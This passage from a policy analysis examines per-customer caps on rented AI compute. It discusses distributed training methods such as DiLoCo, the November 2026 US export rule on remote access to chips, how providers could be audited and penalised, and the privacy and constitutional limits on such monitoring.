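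### Training one model at several sites

Splitting purchases would matter less if chips at different providers could not work on the same model. The customer could then train five models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP but not one of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Distance is an obstacle to ordinary training. Groups of chips hold copies of the same model, and after every step they average the corrections each calculated. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a connection of 5 gigabits per second would take more than five minutes, while a training step may take only seconds.

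Low-communication training reduces how often the sites have to exchange data. The best-known method, DiLoCo, works in rounds:

1. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on different data for a number of steps, *H*.
2. Each site calculates how much its copy has changed.
3. The system averages these changes and uses the average to update the shared model.
4. The sites begin the next round with the updated model.

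The sites exchange data once every *H* steps instead of after every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*. Newer versions send the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips spend less time idle.

By 2025, start-ups had used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google) described a version in which the groups of chips do not wait for one another. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a longer run, the researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (about 3 × 10^22 FLOP). The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and training it needed about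 a hundredth of the bandwidth.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, on standard benchmarks, the model matched one trained in a single data center.

The largest published run that Rahman found is Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, and compressing the updates by a factor of 146 caused almost no loss of quality. The run used 12 percent of the compute that the example customer can use in a year at one provider. A run that combined five such allowances would use about 42 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so these demonstrations do not prove that it would work.

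Rahman estimates that longer rounds waste about 2 to 10 percent of the compute, and compression about 1 percent. Averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart can waste the most, from 10 to 85 percent. That loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger. A customer with five big clusters would need only a few copies of a large model, so its loss should be near the low end. Using different chips need not be a barrier, since Google's method also worked on a mix of two TPU generations.

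Splitting a training run across providers can be worthwhile even if it is quite inefficient. If a customer uses *n* equal allowances and keeps a share *e* of its efficiency, it gets *n* × *e* times as much useful training as it would from one allowance. With five providers, it gets more training than with one unless it loses at least 80 percent of its efficiency.

The evidence is weaker for the largest runs. Rahman based the estimates on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, thought it unclear whether these methods could keep up with frontier training. Rahman still concluded that developers could use them to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold on clusters too small to fall under the proposed monitoring rules, though at a higher cost.

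A regulator should therefore assume that a customer can combine most of the compute it rents, which is also a reason for the "linked data centers" test in the US export rule. Blocking the connections between sites looks less promising. Rahman expects bandwidth limits and internet traffic monitoring to be ineffective, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also doubts that network restrictions would help much. It cites a broader objection by Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governments could not realistically control all of it. This is a serious problem for rules that depend on finding large clusters, but less so for a cap on a customer's total compute, because providers can count the chips they rent out wherever those chips are.

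### Work that splits easily

A company can split inference across providers without any of these training methods. It can run a copy of its finished model at each provider and send each user's request to whichever copy is free. Heim and Egan note that the chips running one copy need fast connections to one another, but the copies can be in different data centers.

Generating training data is just as easy to split. A developer that wants its model to write a trillion tokens can have it write a fifth of them at each of five providers. The text would take roughly 4 terabytes, which the developer could send to its main training site in under two hours at 5 gigabits per second. Reinforcement learning is a little harder to split because the sites generating the model's attempts need updated copies of the model, but Rahman still considers it easier to distribute than the first stage of training.

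A customer can also free chips for training by serving its users from another provider. Suppose the example customer uses 1,500 of its 4,000 H100s to serve users, leaving 2,500 for training. If it rents 1,500 from a second provider to serve them instead, it can train on all 4,000 at the first, a 60 percent increase. Heim and Egan warned that Chinese developers might do something similar by sending smaller jobs to American clouds and keeping their own chips for training. The regulator would therefore need to count a customer's compute across providers even if nobody could train one model at two sites.

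## The limits in US export rules on rented compute

The closest existing law to a per-customer cap is a US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts how much computing power foreign data centers can rent to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule does not affect most customers, but providers must decide whom to count and where, much as they would under a general cap.

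### Renting chips one may not buy

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a US license to obtain advanced AI chips. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to their subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. The developer could still rent the same chips from a data center there.

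According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the gap goes back to 2009. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded that year that providing cloud computing was not subject to its regulations. It took the same position in 2014.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an "interim final rule", meaning that it applies while the public is still commenting on it. It regulates where the chips go rather than simply declaring renting to be a form of export. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to covered companies. Wiley Rein concludes that this narrows BIS's old position on cloud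 computing without completely reversing it.

Chips that never leave the United States therefore seem to fall outside the requirement, even if a Chinese company rents them. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly.

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will consider license applications case by case, and a covered company can get more chips if BIS approves.

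### What 12 million TPP allows

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so a data center can provide up to 757 of them without a license. The same threshold allows about 2,400 of the older A100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

TPP measures speed, so this is a limit on capacity. It does not restrict how long a customer keeps the chips, which makes it looser than the example cap over a year, even though it allows far fewer chips at once:

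| | Export rule threshold | Example customer |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at one time | 757 | 4,000 |
| Chip-hours in a year | 6.6 million | 2.81 million |
| FLOP in a year at 40% utilization | 9.5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization | 10.6 years | 25 years |

In about five months, a customer just below the threshold would use as much compute as the example customer is allowed in a year, and it could then keep computing. In three years, it could perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

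This is still very little compared with frontier training. At the same utilization, 757 H100s would need more than a century to perform the 10^27 operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra. At today's levels of compute, the lack of a cumulative limit hardly matters for a developer trying to reach the frontier. It would matter more if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model to 10^25 FLOP, because a customer below the threshold could perform that many operations in little more than a year.

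### One customer or everyone at the site

The threshold might apply to each covered company separately or to all of them together. Wiley Rein describes it as more than 12 million TPP provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the same amount provided to "companies". BIS uses both forms in its own explanation of the rule. The choice makes a big difference to a site with several Chinese customers:

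| Covered customers at one site | If each has its own threshold | If all share one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One company with 700 H100s | No license | No license |
| Two unrelated companies with 500 each | No license | License |
| Ten unrelated companies with 500 each | No license | License |
| One company with 800 H100s | License | License |

If each company has its own threshold, the rule sets a true per-customer limit and has the weaknesses of one. For example, a Chinese developer could stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s through each of several subsidiaries. The ultimate-parent test would show that the rule covers every subsidiary, but adding their chips together would require a further rule.

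A shared threshold removes the reason to split purchases among companies at one site, but it also makes each customer's access depend on how much the others rent. If one Chinese company already rents 600 H100s, the next can rent only 157 before the provider needs a license, however harmless its work is.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute for covered customers from the compute for everyone else. That advice fits a shared threshold better, because it treats covered customers as a group. A provider would be wise to assume a shared threshold until BIS says otherwise. The firm also recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

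### Linked data centers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster says data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot run 700 H100s in each of two neighboring buildings as one cluster and count the buildings as two data centers.

Unlinked sites seem to get separate thresholds. A customer that rented 757 H100s at each of five such sites would have 3,785, nearly as many as the example customer may hold. The general cap proposed above would count all of a customer's H100s together, whether or not a network linked the sites.

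The definition is harder to apply when the customer links the sites. Suppose a developer rents chips from five unrelated providers and uses low-communication methods to train one model on all of them. The sites are sharing a workload, but each provider may see only a customer that sometimes sends large files over the internet. A provider probably could not account for chips at other companies' sites without one of the methods for sharing information described earlier.

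Inference causes a similar difficulty. A provider that sends users' requests to whichever of its sites is least busy is balancing workloads, so its sites are probably linked. A customer could use its own software to do the same across five separate providers. I expect disputes about this part of the rule because the legal limit depends on a technical arrangement that the customer can change in an afternoon.

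### Knowing who uses the chips

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is very probable. Officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out, so a chip exporter cannot protect itself by not asking who a data center's customers are. BIS requires exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the covered countries.

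These checks resemble the KYC procedure for a general cap, except that the provider has to find out which country a customer's parent is in. For this purpose, it can treat two customers owned by the same Canadian parent as separate, but the rules cover a California company whose parent is in Beijing.

The rule also applies to indirect access. If a data center in Malaysia leases 5,000 H100s to a reseller, and the reseller rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the data center may need a license even though it has no contract with the developer. This is similar to the rule suggested earlier for resellers.

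BIS has also blocked a common exemption that often lets a seller disregard US components if they make up only a small part of a foreign product. Morrison Foerster says companies cannot rely on that exemption here when there is knowledge of a prohibited use, so putting US chips in a foreign-built server does not remove them from the rule.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Brazil buys 2,000 H100s for a local bank. Two years later the bank leaves, and a Chinese developer wants the chips. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the data center's owner, its operator or someone else, then needs a license, even if they took no part in the original export.

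A takeover might have the same effect. If a Chinese group buys the bank while it still holds the chips, the bank's ultimate parent changes, which puts the data center above the threshold even though nobody has moved or reassigned any chips. The provider would therefore have to repeat its ownership checks for as long as it serves the customer, as it would under a general cap.

### Recommender systems

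The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

The exception spares some very large users of chips, but to apply it, the provider has to know what the customer is doing, which a cap on all compute doesn't require. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, runs recommender systems and also develops language models. If a company like that rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations and moves 2,000 of them to language-model training at night, the provider sees no change in its contract or bill.

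Software that distinguishes training from inference would not show whether a customer is training a language model, since recommender systems need training too. The provider could require the customer to keep its recommender on separate servers and declare any other work. It could also watch for network traffic typical of a large language-model run. Without these measures, the provider would rely mostly on the customer's word, and a customer that lied successfully could go far above the threshold.

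### Services that were already running

Data centers that already provided more compute than the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to keep buying American chips, but it may matter less to one that already has all the chips it needs and expects to earn more from a Chinese customer than from its next expansion.

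BIS also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators accused of breaking older rules could point to BIS's statements in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was outside its regulations. A legislature introducing a general cap could avoid this argument by applying the cap only to compute supplied after a stated date.

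Chips already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect get a shorter grace period. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), those shipments have until December 21, 2026, to finish.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier attempt to limit computing power by country. The Biden administration had issued that rule in its last days, in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes its worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

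Most countries outside a group of close US allies would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the years 2025 to 2027. A single buyer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that this allowance was counted by calendar year and that BIS had to be told when a buyer reached it.

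The yearly allowance limited the number of chips delivered, so it did not cap the total computation a buyer could do with them. A buyer that took its full allowance each January would have owned about 5,100 H100s in the third year and could have kept running them for as long as they lasted. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that year, 16 times the example customer's yearly output.

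The calendar-year flaw would have applied here too, since a buyer could have bought 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. Small orders also did not count toward the country quotas, so 100 buyers in one country could have received 170,000 H100s in a year, more than three times the three-year quota. That would have given developers a strong incentive to buy through many small companies.

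The chip industry disliked the rule for other reasons. In comments filed in April 2025, the US semiconductor trade association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that the administration had developed it without formal consultation. It also rejected the government's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. These objections concerned a licensing system for much of the world, so they do not apply directly to the narrower 2026 rule.

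### Screening by Chinese chip buyers

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. It now reviews applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them (BIS, 2026). The TPP threshold limits the speed of each chip but not the number of chips one customer may hold.

According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the policy obliges exporters to require the final recipients of the chips to screen their own customers, so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS was particularly concerned about people on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries.

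This condition bars unauthorized customers from renting any chips, but it sets no cap for approved customers, who could rent every chip a recipient owns. It also makes a Chinese company responsible for keeping some Chinese customers from using American chips. US officials would have a hard time checking the company's records, and the company might face pressure at home to ignore the condition.

### Nvidia's 51 percent demand

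As described earlier, Nvidia has reportedly demanded that its cloud partners sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. This is a private limit on the same market.

The limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Whose compute it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Covered customers of a site or linked sites, singly or together | 12 million TPP (757 H100s) |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country quota | All buyers in a country, except small orders | 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) over three years |
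| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | One buyer | 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year |
| Nvidia's demand | All Chinese customers of a provider | 49% of services |

A percentage limit lets larger providers rent more chips to Chinese companies. If Nvidia measures services in chips, a provider with 20,000 H100s at one site could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, 13 times the number at the government's threshold. A provider with 1,500 could rent 735 and would satisfy both limits without applying for a license.

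The percentage limit may make sense for Nvidia, which could be worried about appearing to supply data centers that exist mainly to serve China. But it does little to stop a Chinese developer from training a large model, because the developer can choose a bigger provider. The legal threshold does not rise with the size of the site, so it will usually be stricter.

### Reasons and objections

BIS (2026) justifies the rule as a way to align controls on remote access with existing controls on physical shipments, so that companies cannot get around the shipment controls by using data centers in other countries. In the rule itself, BIS warns that large amounts of computing power can produce models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

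John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule. He said in a statement that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

BIS also tried to deal with customers moving to more lenient countries. Exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of chips reaching the wrong buyers. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

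The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS has to administer it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The experts who will have to interpret "linked data centers" may therefore have had little say in the wording.

Early figures suggest that the rule is already costly for providers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule appeared. At $5 per chip-hour, that would rent about 287,000 H100s for a year. Some of the business may return if BIS grants licenses.

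SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. If SemiAnalysis is right, limits on renting would slow Chinese developers less than the US government hopes, because many could train in China on chips they already have.

SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may start training in China and running inference overseas. The threshold covers both, but inference is much easier to spread over small, unlinked sites. Heim and Egan feared roughly this outcome in 2023 when they opposed a blanket ban.

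### Limiting customers by nationality

The rule will provide evidence about some parts of a general cap. Providers will have to trace parent companies, keep a running count of chips and notice when a customer's ownership changes. Regulators will learn whether many customers settle just below 757 H100s, which would be a sign that they are splitting up orders to evade the limit. They will also see whether customers move to providers outside the American chip supply chain.

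But a general cap can tolerate more mistakes in identity checks than a limit based on nationality. Under the export rule, a Chinese developer that successfully poses as a Malaysian company faces no limit, and could rent 20,000 H100s from one site. Under the example cap, each new shell company could rent at most 4,000, so the developer would need to deceive the provider five times to get as many.

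Complying with the export limits is also easier commercially than complying with a general cap would be. A provider that turns away a Chinese developer may be able to rent the same chips to an American one, which faces no limit. If every customer had to stop at 4,000 H100s, the provider would have to replace its largest customers with many smaller ones, and might not find enough to fill a big data center.

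## Checking that providers comply, and the costs

Some cloud providers earn much of their income from the customers that a cap would make them turn away, so the regulator needs ways to check the compute ledger without relying on the provider's word.

### Why a provider might look away

CoreWeave's accounts list every customer that brings in at least 10 percent of its revenue, identified by letter instead of name. The table combines figures for January to March from CoreWeave (2026) with later ones from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter that reproduces company filings. The Microsoft figure comes from Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earnings call.

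| Provider | Period | Share of the largest customers |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | July–September 2026 | 30% and 24% of revenue |
| | April–June 2026 | 36%, 26% and 10% |
| | January–March 2026 | 45% and 20% |
| Nebius, another neocloud | July–September 2026 | 33% (largest customer only) |
| Microsoft | End of 2025 | OpenAI: 45% of signed business not yet delivered |

CoreWeave may give the same letter to different customers in different quarters, so these figures do not show whether any one customer is growing or shrinking. The Microsoft figure has probably fallen, because the investor blog techstock01 (2026) reports in *Microsoft* that all the growth in undelivered business in the June quarter came from customers other than frontier AI labs.

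CoreWeave's biggest customer paid it about $1.1 billion in the latest quarter. At $5 per chip-hour, that would rent 220 million chip-hours, or 78 times the example customer's yearly allowance. That allowance is worth only about $14 million a year. If every customer were capped at that amount, CoreWeave would need about 1,040 customers at the limit to earn as much as it does now.

Large customers also help pay for construction. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's third-quarter results included $2.1 billion of customer advances and that the company expects $9 billion in prepayments. A provider that cut off one of these customers might have to return money it had already spent on chips.

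Some providers have a stake in their customers or compete with them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI (Microsoft, 2026). It is also speeding up its own model development and has announced its first reasoning model, according to its mid-2026 investor call. A provider in this position could be lenient with the company it part-owns and strict with a rival lab. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) argues that such conflicts are built into the cloud market, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold a two-thirds share. Ramzanali wants Congress to require cloud providers to treat customers neutrally and to separate from businesses that conflict with their customers' interests. A separated provider would have no lab of its own to favor, but it would still have a financial incentive to be lenient with its biggest customers.

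Enforcing a cap costs a provider less when chips are scarce, because it can sell the capacity to another customer. In August 2026, several customers wanted each GPU that CoreWeave brought online, according to Futurum's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026*. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 25 percent in July and that its finance chief described choosing which customers should get its limited capacity. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said refusing some business made him feel better the next day. But these companies were choosing the business they preferred. Under a cap, many of the customers waiting for chips might already be at their limits. The shortage also may not last.

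### An audit in five steps

An auditor could check one site, for one month, in this order:

1. *Chip inventory.* List every accelerator by serial number and compare the list with the manufacturers' shipping records.
2. *Allocation logs.* Find out which customer held each server, and when.
3. *Invoices.* Compare the logs with bills and bank payments, and ask a sample of customers to confirm what they rented.
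4. *Power records.* Check whether the racks' electricity use fits the logs.
5. *Reconciliation.* Test whether the hours add up:

chips owned × hours in the month = hours sold + hours used internally + idle hours + hours under repair

The provider writes its own allocation logs, so the audit depends on records that other companies also hold. The manufacturer knows how many chips it shipped, the bank knows who paid, and the electricity company knows how much power the site used.

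Suppose the site has 20,000 H100s and the month has 30 days.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Chips owned × 720 hours | 14,400,000 |
| Sold to customers | 11,200,000 |
| Used internally | 1,500,000 |
| Idle | 900,000 |
| Under repair | 300,000 |
| Total recorded | 13,900,000 |
| Missing | 500,000 |

The missing hours would be enough to run about 700 chips all month, or 4,000 chips for five days. They amount to 18 percent of the example customer's yearly allowance.

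The gap may have an innocent explanation. If the provider installed 1,000 of the chips on the 22nd, the auditor has counted 504,000 chip-hours from before they were installed, which is almost exactly the size of the gap. Delivery notes would show whether this happened. Technicians may also have removed broken servers without recording it, or the provider may have left out the time it spends cleaning machines between customers. It would be more worrying if a favored customer or the provider's own lab had used the chips and the provider had kept that use out of its records.

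To settle the question, the auditor needs a power meter on each rack, because electricity bills for the whole site would not be enough. Suppose a busy H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and an idle one draws 0.4. The recorded hours would then use about 18.1 gigawatt-hours in the month, and running the missing chips at full power would add 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 4 percent. But if the chips recorded as sold or in use averaged 5 percent below full power, the site would use 0.9 gigawatt-hours less, which would hide the increase. If a rack's meter shows full power for a week in which the log lists the rack as idle, the log is almost certainly wrong.

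The totals can also be too high. A provider that records more hours than its chips could supply may have chips missing from the inventory, or it may have charged two customers for the same server during a handover.

A provider can break the cap and still report totals that match, for example by giving a customer 600,000 hours too many and recording them as internal use. The auditor could catch this by asking the internal team what it ran and checking who had access to the servers. If the provider instead records the hours as a sale to a shell company, the auditor has to go back to the identity checks.

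The auditor also has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. In mid-2026, CoreWeave had 51 active data centers and 1.5 gigawatts of active power (CoreWeave 2026), enough to run about 1.07 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. A tolerance of 1 percent across the company would let 94 million chip-hours a year go unaccounted for, 33 times the example customer's allowance. The regulator should therefore set the tolerance in chip-hours and apply it to each site.

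The way neoclouds sell chips makes the audit easier. CoreWeave gets 98 percent of its revenue from customers with committed contracts, so an auditor could cover most of its sales by reading a manageable number of agreements. The auditor could also compare its compute ledger with its published accounts. A provider that left a large sale out of the ledger would have to leave the income out of its accounts too, or explain the discrepancy. This comparison would not help with compute that the provider gives to its own lab, which produces no revenue.

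### Safeguards between audits

| Safeguard | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Changing old records | The provider can enter false records from the start |
| On-site inspectors | Undeclared chips and mislabeled racks | Expensive, and inspectors may grow close to the staff |
| Random checks | Regular cheating | They can miss a short overrun |
| Whistleblower channels | Schemes that several employees know about | Somebody has to take the risk of speaking up |
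| Penalties per excess chip-hour | Selling above the cap for profit | They deter little if the provider expects to escape detection |
| Two-person approval | Favors for important customers | Both people may want the sale |

Each entry in a **tamper-evident log** includes a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes the hash in every later one. If the provider sends the latest hash to the regulator each day, it cannot rewrite last month's records without the regulator noticing. This costs little and gives the provider much less time to invent a consistent story.

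**Random checks.** Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that neither the US executive order nor the EU's planned AI Act had practical means for robust spot checks. Visits alone would not be enough to enforce a cap. If a provider secretly lends out 4,000 chips for five days, an inspector who visits on one random day of the month has a one-in-six chance of arriving during the overrun. Four random days raise the chance to about 52 percent. Inspectors should therefore rely on logs for the days when nobody visits, and use visits mainly to test whether the logs are accurate, by picking servers and comparing what each is doing with its log entry.

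**Whistleblowers.** Hiding a large overrun would probably involve engineers, salespeople and accountants. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of what it collects, and a compute regulator could do the same. Without a reward, employees who own shares in the provider might lose money by reporting an overrun.

**Penalties.** A flat fine would be a small business expense for a large provider. The fine should instead grow with the excess compute and allow for the chance that the provider gets away with it:

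fine > extra revenue ÷ probability of detection

Selling the 500,000 missing hours would bring in $2.5 million. If the regulator catches one such case in four, the fine has to exceed $10 million, or $20 per chip-hour, to make cheating unprofitable on average. The regulator can base the fine on the chip-hours the provider supplied, so it does not need to know how many operations the customer performed. A provider that finds and reports its own mistake should pay much less, or it will have a reason to hide honest errors.

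The customer may gain far more from the extra compute than it pays in rent, so fining the provider will not always be enough. The regulator could also subtract twice the excess from the customer's next allowance, and fine the customer if it knew about the overrun.

**Exemptions.** Suppose a hospital group needs another 500,000 chip-hours during an epidemic. Raising its cap would require approval from the regulator and two of the provider's employees, as described earlier. At least one of those employees should work in compliance, so that the provider's approval doesn't come only from people who might benefit from the sale. Each exemption should have a fixed number of chip-hours and an end date. The regulator should publish the total chip-hours granted through exemptions so that outsiders can see whether they are undermining the cap.

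Tamper-evident logs and random checks are probably the best first measures, because they are cheap and each makes up for the other's main weakness. Permanent inspectors make more sense at the largest sites, where a small percentage error can hide a big training run.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) that the US government can probably collect records from cloud providers of how much compute a customer bought and used, but that demanding access to encrypted data would be much harder to defend.

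The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally cover searches by private companies, but a court may treat a company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government. Lu draws on cases about images of child abuse. Google has to report such images when it finds them, but a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for them, because no law required the scanning. By the same reasoning, a provider that reports what it already knows is probably not a government agent. But if a law made it start inspecting customers' training data, a court might well decide that it was acting for the government.

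The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people had no such expectation for the numbers they dialed, because the telephone company recorded them for business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs similarly, but thinks encrypted data is more like the contents of a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues instead that encrypting a text is like translating it into another language, which does not create a right to privacy. Lu replies that the Supreme Court, in recent decisions about mobile phones, has shown more concern for digital privacy than Kerr expected in 2001. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up this protection by accepting a provider's terms of service.

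The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are not too burdensome, and Lu thinks a report of how much compute a training run used would pass this test. A report on whether a model could be used for malicious purposes might fail, because the provider would have to give an opinion. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to build a tool to decrypt customers' data would be compelled speech, since courts have treated some software as expression and the provider has publicly promised privacy. Lu acknowledges that other scholars consider such code purely functional.

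Lu therefore recommends limiting the rules to objective usage figures, but warns that the less regulators learn, the less useful the rules may be. A cap on all compute fits this advice better than a cap on training alone, because a training cap would create pressure to look at what customers are doing.

Audits raise a further problem because providers have their own Fourth Amendment rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. Surprise inspections of a provider's customer records could face the same objection. A regulator could require providers to consent to inspections as a condition of their license, or give them a quick way to challenge a demand while the logs preserve the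 evidence.

### The costs, and how the level of the cap changes them

Audits have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small providers. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. A provider that rents out 20,000 H100s all year at $5 per hour earns $876 million, so the audit takes 0.6 percent of its revenue. For a provider with 500 H100s, it would take 23 percent. Requiring full audits of every provider would therefore strengthen the three companies that already dominate the market. Small providers could instead send in their logs and have occasional random checks, since they have few chips they could hide.

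**Interrupted research.** A laboratory that reaches its limit in October may have to wait months to finish an experiment. The example cap would affect even publicly funded science. The University of Michigan materials project mentioned earlier would have gone well over it. Exemptions would help, but researchers would have to apply for them, and officials would have to judge which projects deserved more compute.

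**Large legitimate users.** The usual reply to worries about cost is that high limits affect very few customers. Heim and colleagues expect their oversight scheme to have little effect on competition, because it targets only customers running workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But the example cap is stricter than that, as the cost of using a full allowance shows:

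| Cumulative cap per year, counted at peak 16-bit speed | H100-hours | Rent at $5 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (the example customer) | 2.81 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28.1 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 281 million | $1.4 billion |
| 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 880 million | $4.4 billion |

The last row is roughly what CoreWeave's largest customer would spend in a year at its latest rate. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave almost every company in the world unaffected, including nearly all research laboratories, but it would still permit a lot of frontier training. At 40 percent utilization, a customer could perform 4 × 10^26 operations a year, four times what Anthropic says it used for most of its 2026 frontier models.

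Even a high cap could matter a great deal to providers, because the very few customers that might exceed it could account for much of a provider's revenue. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* says that nine of the ten leading model developers use CoreWeave.

**Companies that own chips.** The regulator would have to count computing done on chips that companies own, including by a cloud provider's own lab, or the cap would favor companies such as Google. Even then, a company that had trained a strong model before the cap began would have an advantage over newcomers that the cap prevented from training one.

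A cap could also help smaller customers. Chips that a provider refuses to a large developer are available to others, and the extra supply could lower prices, which have recently been rising. This benefit might fade over time, because providers rely on long contracts and advance payments from large customers to build data centers, and might build fewer under a cap. A regulator trying to slow AI development might welcome less construction, but hospitals and universities would have fewer chips to rent.

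**Moving abroad.** A cap gives large customers a stronger reason to move to less regulated countries than identity checks do, because checks still let them buy. The largest would have trouble moving quickly, since few foreign providers could supply 220 million chip-hours in a quarter, and building new sites takes time and requires chips whose export the United States controls. A company that wanted 5,000 H100s could find them abroad much more easily, so a low cap would probably drive away more customers than a high one.
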